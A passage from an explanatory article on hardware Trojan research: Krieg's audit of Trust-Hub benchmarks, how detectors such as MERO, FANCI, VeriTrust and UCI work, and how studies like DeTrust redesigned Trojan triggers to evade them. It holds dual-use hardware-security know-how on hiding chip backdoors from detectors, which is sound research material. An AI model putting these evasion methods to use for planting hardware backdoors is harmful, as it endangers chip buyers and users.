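| memctrl | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **All** | **82** | **8** | **75** | **34** | **46** | **3** |

All the AES benchmarks add files, modules or ports. Many also share AES-T800's faults, which are latches in the trigger and an output that nobody would connect.

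AES-T2300 to AES-T2800 flip the lowest bit of the ciphertext. Krieg marked them as not malicious because he couldn't see what an attacker would gain. That seems too strict, since the altered ciphertext no longer decrypts to the original message and his own definition includes damage to integrity. Most of these six also have triggers that fire too easily, because they watch internal signals that are supposed to change rarely but change several times even in a short test.

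The four PIC16F84 Trojans use a counter as a trigger that relies on latches and misbehaves after synthesis. Krieg also processed these designs with Vivado so that his findings wouldn't depend on one set of tools.

In the RS232 benchmarks that come as RTL code, the host circuit, a serial port, cannot send data. The Trojans in RS232-T100 to T901 still work as documented, stay hidden and survive synthesis. Those in T2100 to T2400 also set an output byte to zero, which their documentation doesn't mention. The MC8051 microcontroller lacks a read-only memory that a synthesis program could turn into gates.

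Many of the netlist benchmarks have a wiring mistake in the trigger. Both inputs of one AND gate connect to the same signal, while another signal, Tj_OUT2, which presumably should feed one of those inputs, drives nothing. The gate therefore passes its input through unchanged, so part of the trigger condition is never checked and the trigger fires more easily than documented.

### Triggers that nothing could fire

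Krieg and the builders disagree most seriously about the netlists. Krieg used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to look for inputs that would activate the triggers, and in almost all cases it found none. He gives wb_conmax-T100 as an example. He also could not confirm that RS232-T1000 to T2000 work.

Shakya and colleagues wrote earlier that they checked their triggers with the test-generation program TetraMAX and supplied the exact patterns that fire them with the netlist benchmarks. Krieg asks for the same thing, a test program that makes the Trojan misbehave.

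Krieg's explanation is that the builders connected the triggers to "untestable redundant nets", wires whose effect other logic masks. The builders' figures don't support this for the ISCAS '89 hosts, because their structural analysis found no untestable faults in s35932, s38417 or s38584. It found only eight in the much larger b19. More likely, each net can take its required value, but the nets cannot all do so at once.

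TetraMAX should have caught such combinations, but the builders describe the check as part of "a separate flow" and don't say which published benchmarks went through it. The published triggers in s35932 may well have been made outside that flow, because it builds triggers from rare nets and the builders estimate that s35932 has none.

Scan chains may also explain part of the difference. Test-generation programs usually assume that the tester can load any value into the registers through these chains, and the builders' switching estimates likewise treat every stored bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. But some combinations of register values never occur when the circuit runs normally. If a trigger needs one of these combinations, a tester could fire it through the scan chains, while a solver that runs the circuit forward from reset would correctly find no way to do so. Such a Trojan would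 be useless to an attacker who controls only the ordinary inputs.

The fault could also be in the files or in Krieg's analysis of them. The builders connected their Trojans by hand after the check, which could have broken a correct trigger, although the AND-gate mistake that Krieg describes would make a trigger easier to fire. Krieg wrote his own library to translate the commercial gates into a form Yosys can read, and an error there would have affected every netlist. He doesn't give the solver's settings or say how many clock cycles it covered.

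Researchers could test whether the planted Trojans work by applying the documented trigger pattern to each netlist and observing the payload, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### An earlier classification

Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design*, had already sorted many of the same benchmarks, without asking whether the triggers fire. They wanted to know how hard the Trojans would be to detect. Three of their measures are:

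- d, the number of wires that carry the trigger's signal to the payload;
- t, the number of clock cycles between the trigger firing and the damage appearing at an output;
- α, the probability that the output looks normal even though the trigger has fired.

Their example for α is a circuit that adds two bits, A and B, with a Trojan that outputs B instead of the correct sum bit whenever A equals B. If both are 1, the output is 1 instead of 0. If both are 0, the output is 0, which is correct. The Trojan is active in both cases but makes the output wrong in only one, so α is 0.5.

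Haider and colleagues calculated these values for 40 Trust-Hub benchmarks. The values of t ranged from 0 to 8 cycles, and α reached 0.99 for s38417-T200. In all 40, d was 1, which means a single wire carries the trigger signal. That wire almost always has the same value, so a detector can look for wires like this.

A Trojan with d = 2 is harder to find. In one that the researchers designed, two wires switch frequently in normal operation and carry the same value until a counter reaches a certain number. The wires then differ, and the circuit leaks a secret. Neither wire looks suspicious by itself. The researchers concluded that a detector's success on Trust-Hub showed little about how well it would detect Trojans of this kind.

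This classification leaves out AES, whose Trojans mostly leak through side channels such as power consumption, and gives no values for the two microcontrollers. To estimate α, Haider and colleagues assumed that the trigger had fired and calculated the chance that each gate on the way to the output would pass the effect on. Their values therefore describe what would happen if the triggers worked, but Krieg could not fire the triggers in most of the netlists.

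The two studies agree on RS232-T200. Haider and colleagues found that it has no payload, and Krieg marked it as not malicious. They disagree on RS232-T1800, which only adds three inverters to waste energy. Haider and colleagues left it out because a synthesis program would remove the inverters, but Krieg marked it as both malicious and persistent.

### How much depends on Krieg's criteria

The stealthiness criterion is the easiest to dispute. The reviewers could compare the infected folder with a clean one only because the benchmark designers had published both. A company that buys a block from a malicious supplier has no clean folder, and the supplier also writes the data sheet and could describe the Capacitance output there as a test pin. Krieg counts mixed tabs and spaces against a Trojan too, but a netlist contains no indentation or file names, and a detector that reads one would process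 an extra port as another output.

But stealthiness hardly affects the total. Without that requirement, BasicRSA-T300 and T400 also pass, which raises the count from three benchmarks to five. Krieg doesn't say what made those two conspicuous, though Slayback's schematic labels one T300 register TrojanCounter. Dropping the maliciousness or persistence requirement alone doesn't let any more benchmarks pass.

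Without the correctness criterion, 33 would pass. The 30 that fail on correctness alone fall into three groups:

- nine RS232 benchmarks in RTL code, where the Trojan works and the serial port doesn't;
- twenty netlists, for which the question is whether the trigger can fire;
- one MC8051 benchmark without a usable memory.

A more lenient test would require only that the Trojan do what its documentation says and survive synthesis. Going by Krieg's marks and his remarks on the RS232 host, 17 of the 82 pass. These are the five above, all ten Trojans from RS232-T100 to T901 (including T200, which he marked as not malicious), and AES-T2300 and T2400. If the triggers in all 22 disputed netlists (the twenty above and two that also failed on stealthiness) worked, the number would rise to 39, still less than half. The collection therefore has a real problem on any reading, but "three out of 83" is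 the strictest way to describe the problem.

Krieg's yes-or-no marks also leave out some of the uncertainty in his analysis, where he repeatedly writes that AES-T800 "may" violate a property. The paper sets out its full reasoning only for that benchmark. He also writes that most of the MC8051 benchmarks survive RTL synthesis, but marks only three of the seven as persistent in the table.

His persistence test could err in either direction. He counted a Trojan as persistent if it survived RTL synthesis, but more Trojans might disappear when the design is mapped to a particular factory's gates, which he didn't do. On the other hand, some of the AES Trojans would survive if a customer connected the extra output.

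He also left out 24 benchmarks. Eight are physical Trojans, such as narrowed power lines, that come without clean versions, and his search of one publisher's library found no experiments that used them. Two are the TRIT circuits. He skipped the other 14, which are netlists built on b15, b19, s15850 and the Ethernet controller, because he considered them similar to others in the study. They include EthernetMAC10GE-T710, which has an extremely rare trigger. Even if all 24 worked, only 27 of the 106 benchmarks would pass his test.

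### Which detector results still stand

Krieg lists the host circuits on which developers tested four well-known detectors. FANCI analyses the logic without running it, VeriTrust runs the design, HaTCh uses formal methods, and VIPR uses machine learning. The tests of FANCI, VeriTrust and VIPR used only hosts for which he found no fully effective Trojan, apart from s15850, which he didn't examine. The HaTCh tests also used BasicRSA and wb_conmax, which have one each. How much the lack of fully effective Trojans matters depends on how the detector works.

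Triggers that cannot fire distort results most for methods that try to activate the Trojan with test inputs. Each such Trojan counts as an unavoidable miss, which makes the measured activation rate too low. A trigger that synthesis has left permanently on makes the rate too high, because any test will activate it.

Detectors that classify gates in a netlist are less affected. The planted gates are in the file whether or not they can fire, so a score for finding them is still correct. That score may not carry over to working Trojans, because a trigger that can never fire leaves its payload wire permanently at one value, which may make it easier to spot than a trigger that occasionally fires.

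Tests that measure power or timing on a real chip are the most vulnerable when synthesis removes the Trojan, because any difference that the detector reports must then come from something else. Anyone who used the AES benchmarks for such tests would have to show that the Trojan was still present after synthesis.

Krieg's results cast less doubt on methods that check RTL code, because the malicious code is already there before synthesis. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) reports finding every Trojan in Trust-Hub's encryption circuits. Its method also proved the clean AES versions free of the Trojans it looks for. Trust-Hub supplies no clean version of the RSA circuit, so the researchers removed those Trojans by hand, and the method passed the result after they had dealt with two false alarms. These findings show that the method detects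 this kind of code, even if the same Trojans fail after synthesis.

Krieg marked AES-T1000 as not persistent, but *Design for Assurance* (2023) worked out its exact trigger condition by running SAT proofs in Yosys on a flattened version of the design, tracing the trigger signal back through two sets of registers. Both results can be true if Krieg's mark refers to a payload that vanishes when its output is left unconnected, because the proofs concerned only the trigger. He doesn't give a separate reason for AES-T1000.

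The broken host circuits mainly affect false alarms. A detector that flags logic in the RS232 transmitter may have found a part that really doesn't work, but this would be scored as a false alarm under the benchmark's documentation. The miswired AND gates cast doubt on the documented trigger probabilities, so researchers who rank Trojans by difficulty should measure those probabilities again.

### Repairs and replies since 2023

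The Trust-Hub team doesn't appear to have published a reply to the audit, which other researchers have mostly accepted. *Trojan Playground* (2023), which describes a tool for inserting Trojans automatically, lists several of Krieg's nine groups of flaws as reasons to doubt that Trust-Hub is suitable for security evaluations.

In *SENTAUR*, Bhandari, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2024) repaired AES-T800 by having the language model GPT-4 write a new trigger that stores its progress in clocked registers. In simulation after synthesis with Vivado, the trigger fired once the four blocks had arrived, as the original documentation specifies. The researchers claim that the new version is correct and persistent, but not that it is stealthy. They fixed only the trigger, which is one fault in one benchmark. Krieg had recommended more general changes, including shorter malicious code, a test program for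 every Trojan, and some benchmarks whose Trojans the designers keep secret.

The netlist files still cause problems. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) reports two undriven wires, which it treats as inputs. It excludes s38584-T300 because the file uses some names twice, so different programs can read it as different circuits. This might also explain why Krieg couldn't fire some of the triggers. Removing the other affected designs as well did not change the ranking of the paper's tree-based classifiers.

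## How detectors search a design without being told where to look

A detector starts with a chip or a design file and no information about which wires, if any, belong to a Trojan. Developers have tried four broad approaches, which require different things from the user.

| Approach | Examples | What the user supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test generation | MERO, TARMAC | a clean netlist and the chips to check | test inputs; a fired Trojan gives a wrong output |
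| Side-channel measurement | power and delay comparison, MERS, MaxSense | chips to measure and a golden reference | chips whose readings deviate |
| Logic analysis | UCI, VeriTrust, FANCI | the suspect design; UCI and VeriTrust also need tests | a list of suspicious wires |
| Formal methods | HaTCh, property checking | the suspect design and a statement of what to rule out | a guarantee or a counterexample |

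Most of these methods date from 2009 to 2021. Their scores are history, and researchers have since defeated several of them.

### Choosing inputs that might fire the trigger

A design house that checks its foundry's chips against its own netlist needs inputs that activate a Trojan's trigger, which random inputs almost never do. MERO, published in 2009, instead uses inputs chosen to set nets to values they rarely take.

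The user gives MERO the netlist, a threshold below which a net counts as rare, and a number K. As Gohil and colleagues describe it, MERO flips bits in random inputs to build a test set that drives every rare net to its rare value K times. The tests aren't chosen for any particular trigger. MERO's designers reasoned that if every rare net takes its rare value often enough, the few nets an attacker chose will probably do so at the same moment.

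If a trigger needs four independent rare nets, and each takes its rare value in 1% of random inputs, ten thousand random inputs have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing it. If each net instead takes its rare value 1,000 times in a set of ten thousand MERO inputs, all four do so together in about one input in 10,000, and the set has roughly a 63% chance of firing the trigger. For a trigger with eight such nets, the same set has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

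TARMAC, published in 2021, looks for groups of rare nets that can all take their rare values at once. The rare nets can be drawn as points in a graph, with a line between two points if some input gives both nets their rare values. TARMAC lists the largest *cliques*, which are groups where every point connects to every other, and generates inputs from them. An input that sets a whole group of 20 nets to their rare values fires all 4,845 possible four-net triggers within the group, and all 125,970 eight-net triggers. Each group still needs a check, because such an input may not exist even when every pair is connected. For example, if one net is the exclusive-or of two others, any two of the three can be 1 together but all three cannot.

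Gohil and colleagues collected the activation rates the developers claimed. MERO's was 93.5% and TARMAC's 93.1%. GA+SAT, which combines a genetic algorithm with a SAT solver, had 79.4%, and TGRL, which learns to generate inputs by trial and error, had 96.1%. These figures can't be used to rank the methods because the developers used different circuits and Trojans. The largest circuit used to test MERO was s35932, with about 6,500 gates, while TARMAC's was a processor with about 25,000. By the Trust-Hub team's measure, s35932 has no rare nets, so MERO's developers probably used a loose definition of "rare" there.

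An activation rate also counts a Trojan as found once its trigger fires, even if the damage never reaches an output where the tester could see it. All four developers placed their Trojans at random on rare nets, although a real attacker could pick the combinations that these inputs are least likely to reach.

### Measuring power and delay

A Trojan's gates also draw current when they switch, leak a little when they don't, and slow down the wires they connect to. In side-channel detection, engineers look for these effects by comparing a chip's current and delays with those of a reference chip, called a golden chip, which they have to take apart afterwards to be sure it had no Trojan.

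Comparing a block's power and delay with reference figures suits cases where the foundry is suspect, but not cases where the block's supplier is. Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* that the supplier of a purchased block also defines its reference figures.

The main difficulty is that the signal is tiny. In the Trust-Hub team's simulation of the Ethernet controller, a random input caused about 20,400 transitions on average. A 12-cell comparator would add 0.06% to that if every cell switched once. Chips from the same factory differ from one another by far more; Dupuis, Di Natale and colleagues (2014), in *On the Effectiveness of Hardware Trojan Horse Detection via Side-Channel Analysis*, put the variation in circuits of their day at around 15%.

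Researchers have tried to reduce activity elsewhere in the chip so that the Trojan stands out. Some choose inputs that keep one region busy and the rest idle. Others hold the inputs constant for several clock cycles so that the legitimate logic settles. One method compares a chip's current with its maximum speed. Manufacturing differences shift the two together, but a Trojan adds current without a matching change in speed.

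MERS, published in 2016, adapts MERO to power measurement. It generates inputs that switch each rare net from its common value to its rare one K times, which raises the chance that some of the Trojan's gates switch too. MaxSense, published in 2021, looks for inputs that cause as much switching as possible in malicious logic and as little as possible elsewhere. Developers score such methods by *sensitivity*:

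sensitivity = max |switching with Trojan − switching without| / switching without

The maximum is over all pairs of consecutive test inputs. For the 12-cell comparator above, the ratio was 0.06%. A pair of inputs that caused only 200 transitions in the clean circuit and still switched all 12 cells would raise it to 6%. According to Gohil and colleagues, MaxSense's developers claimed 96.6% efficacy, again on randomly inserted Trojans, and the method was 62 times better than MERS. The formula counts gate switches, but testers still have to detect the difference in a real chip's current.

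Dupuis and colleagues doubted much of the earlier evidence. Of the twelve experiments they reviewed, five simulated the circuit as a netlist, which leaves out the effects of placement and wiring, and five simulated a layout. The other two didn't specify. They found very few measurements on physical devices, all on field-programmable chips. Some of the experiments also used Trojans large enough for almost any measurement to reveal.

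To find out how much the simulation matters, they estimated the Trojan's effect on power in several ways for each of three Trust-Hub circuits. The b19 Trojan has 83 extra cells in a circuit of 62,803, and the s15850 Trojan has 27 extra cells in a circuit of 2,155. The AES Trojan comes as RTL code. The table gives the change in dynamic power, which is the power a circuit uses when its gates switch.

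| Circuit | Netlist | Separate layouts for clean and infected versions | Trojan added in the free space of the clean layout | Trojan layout from Trust-Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b19 | −0.94% | +0.05% | −52.5% | +0.09% |
| s15850 | −0.41% | −1.9% | −16.3% | not available |
| AES | +1.87% | +2.55% | +1.28% | not available |

Adding 83 cells cannot halve the power consumption of a circuit with more than 60,000 cells. The large drops must come from the design software, and Dupuis and colleagues found that the layout tools had optimised the clean and infected versions of s15850 differently. The third column matters most because it was meant to represent a foundry adding gates to a finished layout.

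Delays varied just as much with the simulation method. The 32 wires that feed the s15850 trigger became 5.9% slower on average in the netlist simulation, 7.3% slower with separate layouts and 45% slower with the Trojan placed in the clean layout's free space. One path slowed by more than 300%. Depending on the simulation, a researcher could report that a delay test easily detects this Trojan or barely detects it. The AES circuit had a different problem, because its infected version had 135 fewer cells than the clean one after synthesis, and a foundry could not reduce the cell count by adding a Trojan.

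Dupuis and colleagues' objections to the measurements would remain even with a perfect simulation. A Trojan's switching power can be measured only if its gates switch. An attacker can hide the extra delay by attaching the Trojan to fast paths, as the Trust-Hub team did, or cancel it by enlarging the gate that drives a tapped wire. Dupuis and colleagues concluded that delay-based detection did "not seem realistic", and they asked for layout-level simulation and more representative Trojans in future tests.

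### Finding logic that almost never matters

A buyer who has the code or netlist of a block, but no clean version, can search for logic that seems to do nothing. A simple circuit from Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014), in *DeTrust*, makes it easy to compare three such detectors. The clean circuit has two inputs, d1 and d2, and outputs d1 AND d2. The Trojan adds two trigger inputs, t1 and t2, and when both are 1 the output is simply d2:

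f = (d1 AND d2) OR (t1 AND t2 AND d2)

Unused Circuit Identification (UCI), which Matthew Hicks and colleagues introduced in 2010, maps how data flows through the code and lists every pair of signals in which one depends on the other. It then adds tracking logic, runs the normal design tests, and reports the pairs whose values never differed. In the example, the wire that carries d1 AND d2 has the same value as f in every test that doesn't fire the trigger. The gate between them only passes that value through unchanged in those tests, so UCI flags it.

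VeriTrust (2013) also runs the tests, but it looks for inputs that don't affect the output during them. The circuit's truth table has 16 rows, and if the trigger never fires, the tests never reach the four rows where t1 and t2 are both 1. VeriTrust treats the outputs in these rows as unknown. In the other 12 rows, the output equals d1 AND d2 whatever t1 and t2 are, so VeriTrust flags t1 and t2 as redundant. To save memory, it records which logical terms the tests activate instead of storing every row.

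FANCI (2013), developed at Columbia University, doesn't need tests. For each wire in the design, it works out how often each input to the logic behind that wire can change its value. This share is the input's *control value*:

control value = rows in which flipping the input changes the output / all rows

| Input | Rows in which flipping it changes f | Control value |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 2 of 16 | 0.125 |
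| t2 | 2 of 16 | 0.125 |
| d1 | 6 of 16 | 0.375 |
| d2 | 10 of 16 | 0.625 |

FANCI then combines the control values, for instance by taking their mean (0.3125 here), and flags the wire if the result is below a threshold. Each additional input doubles the size of the truth table, so for larger circuits FANCI samples a fixed number of rows. It can also use *triviality*, a measure of how close a wire is to always having the same value.

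The trigger in the serial-line Trojan described earlier is in effect an AND gate with 16 inputs. Flipping one input changes the output only if the other 15 have the right values, which happens in one case in 2¹⁵ (32,768). The control value of every input is therefore about 0.00003. FANCI's developers suggested a threshold of 0.001, so the tool flags this trigger easily. If it samples 32,768 rows, it will probably find few or no rows where flipping the input changes the output, and its estimate will still be far below the threshold.

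FANCI's and VeriTrust's developers each reported that their tool flagged every Trust-Hub Trojan they tried. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a much cruder check that flags any code the tests never run also catches many of these Trojans. Some of the "unused" logic may also really have been dead, since Krieg's audit found no fully working Trojan in the hosts used to test the two tools.

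### Proving that a Trojan is absent

Formal tools cover every possible input, so a Trojan gains no advantage from having a rare trigger. If the user has a trusted model of the design, a tool can try to prove that the design always behaves like the model. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a full proof was still computationally infeasible for large circuits, and a buyer often has no trusted model.

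Without a trusted reference design, the user has to say what would count as malicious. *Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a single AND gate. Nothing in the gate shows whether it belongs to the design or to a backdoor. One solution is to prove a narrow property that every Trojan-free design of a certain type should have, as the 2023 golden-free method did for encryption circuits.

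Another solution is to define a class of Trojans and guarantee detection of all of them. Haider and colleagues argued for this in 2016, objecting that existing tools offered a low miss rate only on a small, fixed set of public examples. They wanted a negligible miss rate across a class whose size grows exponentially with the number of wires. Their class covers only Trojans that have a trigger and do their damage through ordinary outputs, in circuits whose correct behaviour can be fully predicted from the specification.

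The computation needed for such a guarantee depends on d, the number of wires in the trigger signal. In a design with 10,000 wires, a tool must consider 20,000 wire-and-value combinations for single wires, about 200 million for pairs, and about 1.3 trillion for triples. Haider and colleagues also define l, a measure of how far apart the trigger wires are. If the wires must be close together, a tool can skip most combinations, but an attacker who spreads them out makes the search larger.

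HaTCh is the formal method among the detectors Krieg discusses. It was tested on the Trust-Hub designs BasicRSA and wb_conmax, which include some Trojans that passed Krieg's audit. If the tests used those Trojans, HaTCh's Trust-Hub results are somewhat more reliable than those of FANCI and VeriTrust.

### How researchers defeated UCI

UCI was vulnerable because it examined how the gates were connected, which an attacker can rearrange. Sturton and colleagues, including UCI co-inventors Hicks and Samuel King, showed this in 2011.

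A program generated every circuit with up to three gates, two trigger inputs and one or two ordinary inputs. It kept the circuits in which the trigger inputs had no effect unless both were 1, setting both to 1 changed the output for at least one combination of ordinary inputs, and no two dependent wires stayed equal while the trigger was off. Each circuit it kept was a small backdoor that UCI would miss if the tests were thorough. With few tests, UCI might still flag part of the backdoor, but it would also flag much of the legitimate design.

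The example circuit can be rearranged in this way with four gates:

f = (d2 AND (d1 OR t1)) AND (d1 OR t2)

This has the same truth table as before, but no wire carries d1 AND d2 anymore. Any two dependent wires now differ for some input that leaves the trigger off, so UCI flags nothing. VeriTrust would still flag t1 and t2, because it analyzes the function, not the wiring.

Sturton and colleagues put one of their circuits into Leon3, an open-source processor. The circuit let an ordinary Linux program enter supervisor mode and control the whole machine by executing a secret sequence of instructions. UCI didn't detect the change. The researchers saw "no easy fix", because any method that learns correct behaviour only from a limited set of tests will have the same difficulty.

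### How FANCI and VeriTrust lost their lead

FANCI's developers tested it against outside attackers in the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, a student and research competition. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) report the results in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*. The attacking teams could design any circuit they liked and hide one backdoor in it. The defenders had about three days for the whole set of designs, and spent about an hour per design on manual inspection after running FANCI.

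FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor, including one triggered by a secret 66-bit code. It missed most of the backdoors that were often active, because it looks for rarely used logic. For example, one team's backdoor turned on with the reset signal, and another's was on for half of every clock cycle. Ordinary tests should catch many of these, and Waksman and colleagues recommended using them alongside FANCI. The defenders knew that every design contained exactly one backdoor, which gave them a reason to keep looking, so the contest is weak evidence of how FANCI would perform on mostly clean designs.

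One team exposed a weakness in FANCI that mattered more later by spreading its trigger across many stages with flip-flops in between. FANCI had trouble with this trigger because it mostly treated flip-flops as barriers and didn't analyse the logic beyond them. FANCI's developers had already described this tactic in their original paper as a "pathological pipeline", and expected an engineer to notice such an odd design.

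Later in 2014, Zhang and colleagues developed DeTrust, a general method for exploiting the weakness. DeTrust redesigns an existing Trojan's trigger without changing what the Trojan does. It also defeated VeriTrust, a detector their own Hong Kong laboratory had developed.

To evade FANCI, DeTrust splits the trigger so that no block of logic between flip-flops has more than four trigger inputs. The 16-input AND gate, for instance, can become four AND gates with four inputs each, whose results go into flip-flops. One clock cycle later, a fifth gate combines the four stored bits, so the trigger still requires the same 16 values. Every input to a four-input AND gate has a control value of 0.125, which is unremarkable.

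To evade VeriTrust, DeTrust mixes the trigger with legitimate signals before storing it. The example circuit could store three values:

h1 = d1 OR t1, h2 = d1 OR t2, h3 = d2

In the next clock cycle, the circuit would output h1 AND h2 AND h3. If t1 and t2 are both 1, then h1 and h2 are both 1 whatever d1 is, and the output is d2, as the attacker wants. But h1 and h2 are also both 1 in normal operation whenever d1 is 1. All eight combinations of h1, h2 and h3 can occur without firing the trigger, so none of the three looks redundant. In the first step, t1 does not look redundant either, because it changes h1. VeriTrust's developers had written that it would not miss a true trigger input, but they assumed that the trigger and the payload met within one block of logic.

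The extra stage delays the output by a cycle, which testers would notice. Zhang and colleagues avoided the delay in their demonstration on OpenRISC, an open-source processor, by feeding some signals in one cycle early. Their Trojan takes about 80 lines of code and gives an attacker full control of the processor after a particular instruction appears twice in a row.

### Why no threshold worked any more

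With a threshold of 0.001, FANCI flags an AND gate only if it has at least 11 inputs, because the control value is 1 in 1,024 with 11 inputs and 1 in 512 with 10. An attacker can stay above the threshold by building the logic from smaller pieces. Because the FANCI algorithm is published, the attacker can also run it on the design before delivering it.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because Trojan-free circuits also contain many small gates. Zhang and colleagues inserted one DeTrust Trojan into each of five designs, and the signals in these Trojans scored around 0.1. They then raised FANCI's threshold just far enough to catch each Trojan and counted the false alarms.

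| Host | Gates | Trojan gates | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| s15850 | 10,369 | 148 | 34.8% |
| s38417 | 24,370 | 148 | 34.2% |
| s38584 | 21,066 | 148 | 30.8% |
| wb_conmax | 75,352 | 178 | 40.1% |
| OpenRISC | 143,172 | 184 | 44.1% |

In OpenRISC, the Trojan makes up 0.13% of the gates. If its share of the wires is similar, about three in every thousand flagged wires would belong to the Trojan. An engineer would have to inspect nearly half the processor to find it.

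VeriTrust has no numerical threshold to raise, but running more tests has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues moved ten known Trojans, seven of them from Trust-Hub, into OpenRISC and redesigned them with DeTrust. They used five of the processor's 17 test programs while building the Trojans and the other 12 to check them. After all 12 ran, UCI and VeriTrust detected none of the ten. With fewer than about four tests, both tools flagged some of the Trojans, but also far more legitimate logic. Twelve programs is a small test suite for a processor. A larger one might fire a trigger by chance, but it would also make UCI and VeriTrust less likely to flag the Trojan's signals, because each new test can only shorten their lists of suspects.

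Even if the attacker does nothing to evade detection, a fixed threshold that suits one design may be badly wrong for another. Gaikwad and colleagues inserted a Trojan from the same eight-input template into two circuits, RS232 and s38417. The trigger's output was 1 with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in RS232 and 1 × 10⁻⁹ in s38417. A standard score for how hard it is to set that output to 1 was 43 in RS232 and 271 in s38417.

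Strong results on Trust-Hub hid these problems. Haider and colleagues found that its Trojans each have a single trigger wire that is almost constant, so a threshold can easily separate it from ordinary logic.

### What the defenders proposed next

Waksman and colleagues suggested treating flip-flops as plain wires, so that adding them would no longer hide a Trojan. Zhang and colleagues worked out a version of this for both FANCI and VeriTrust, in which the tool copies the logic once for each clock cycle and connects the copies. This turns a trigger spread over several cycles back into one large block of logic. In one example, the control value of the trigger inputs falls to about 1 in 2⁶³, so FANCI would flag the trigger.

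Extending the analysis to triggers that span several cycles takes a lot of computation. The defender doesn't know how many cycles to cover and has to try one, two, three and so on, while the truth tables grow exponentially. In the worst case, the tool checks every state that the circuit can reach. The extension would also raise more false alarms, because legitimate inputs have tiny control values too when the analysis covers many cycles. If a circuit feeds its output back into its input, the analysis also has no natural place to stop.

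Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended searching less of the chip. The defender first decides which parts matter most, such as the encryption unit, then traces which logic can influence them, and runs the extended tools only on that logic. They admitted choosing what to protect was still an open problem. The tools would not examine a backdoor in a part that nobody thought was important.

Waksman made FANCI the first of three independent steps for securing a design, assuming that an attacker can defeat any single method. Making a Trojan active more often helps it evade FANCI but makes it more likely to fail ordinary tests, and making it active less often does the reverse. DeTrust's Trojans evade both FANCI and ordinary tests, but they take more work to design.

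By 2021 many researchers had replaced the single threshold with machine-learning classifiers. Gaikwad and colleagues explain that a detector that uses only one or two features is easy to evade, while one that combines many should be harder.

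## How the choice of test set changes a detector's score

Developers train a machine-learning detector on circuits in which the Trojan is already marked, then test it on other marked circuits. Many take both sets from Trust-Hub, where half of the benchmarks use one of just two host circuits. Unless developers divide the files carefully, they will test the detector on circuits nearly identical to those in its training set.

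### How a learned detector labels gates and designs

Many learned detectors examine a netlist one gate at a time. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, which Hang Xiao and four co-authors published in September 2026, uses a typical design. Their program describes each gate by 36 numbers, called features:

- 13 describe the gate's place in the circuit, such as how many inputs it has, how many other gates it feeds, and how many gates lie between it and the nearest flip-flop;
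- 16 record what type of gate it is;
- 7 come from a simulation and describe how often the gate's wires change value.

A gate in the trigger of the serial-line Trojan would have several inputs, feed only one other gate and almost never change its output.

Xiao and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on these features. Their random forest has 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a gate (such as whether it feeds more than one other gate) and gives a probability that the gate belongs to a Trojan. The forest averages the 400 probabilities. XGBoost also uses 400 trees but builds them one after another, so that each corrects the errors of the trees before it. Logistic regression multiplies every feature by a weight and converts the sum of the results to a probability. All three label a gate as Trojan if the probability is at least 0.5.

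The 16 netlists contain 49,124 gates, of which 340 (0.69%) belong to Trojans. A program that called every gate clean would be right 99.3% of the time and find no Trojans. To keep their models from learning to do this, the researchers gave extra weight to errors on Trojan gates. In XGBoost, the weight is the ratio of clean gates to Trojan gates, about 143 for the whole set.

Other detectors give one verdict for a whole design. A well-known example is GNN4TJ, a graph neural network introduced in 2021 that works on RTL code. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an extended version that also works on netlists.

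The program first merges the design's files and converts the code into a data-flow graph, in which the nodes are signals and operations and the arrows show which values depend on which. It then gives each node a list of numbers. According to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), a survey, the only information in this list at the start is the type of operation, such as a comparison or an exclusive-or. Each layer of the network then updates all the lists at once:

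X′ = σ(D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) X W)

X holds the current lists, one row per node. A records which nodes are connected, and counts every node as connected to itself. D holds each node's number of connections, which keeps nodes with many connections from dominating. W is a table of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. After one layer, a node's list also reflects its neighbours. GNN4TJ has two layers, so each node's final list reflects all nodes within two steps of it.

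A trained scoring layer then keeps the highest-scoring nodes, for example the top 60%, and discards the rest. The program merges the remaining nodes' lists into one list for the whole design, and a small neural network converts it into two probabilities, "infected" and "clean". The output does not show where in the design a Trojan is.

Yasaei and colleagues reported a recall of 97% on RTL code, in 21 milliseconds, and 84% on netlists, in about 13 seconds. They tested on a data set they had built by expanding Trust-Hub, and they claim that the method finds Trojans it was not trained on. Recall does not measure false alarms, and the strength of the claim about unknown Trojans depends on how much the test designs differed from the training designs.

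### Testing on a familiar circuit

Xiao and colleagues measured how much that difference matters for detectors that label gates. They kept the features, classifiers, settings and threshold the same, and changed only which gates they held back for testing. Their netlists come from five host families:

| Host family | Gates | Trojan gates | Clean gates per Trojan gate | Netlists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
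| RS232 | 1,505 | 89 | 16 | 7 |
| s15850 | 2,182 | 26 | 83 | 1 |
| s35932 | 16,341 | 62 | 263 | 3 |
| s38417 | 16,058 | 71 | 225 | 3 |
| s38584 | 13,038 | 92 | 141 | 2 |
| **All** | **49,124** | **340** | **143** | **16** |

In the *pooled* test, they split the gates from all the netlists at random into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. In the *netlist* test, they held out one netlist at a time but left other Trojan-infected versions of the same host in the training set. In the *family* test, they held out every netlist built on one host. They calculated the scores for each family and averaged the five results, so that RS232 would count as much as the larger circuits.

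| Held back for testing | Random forest F1 | Random forest AP | XGBoost F1 | XGBoost AP | Logistic regression F1 | Logistic regression AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
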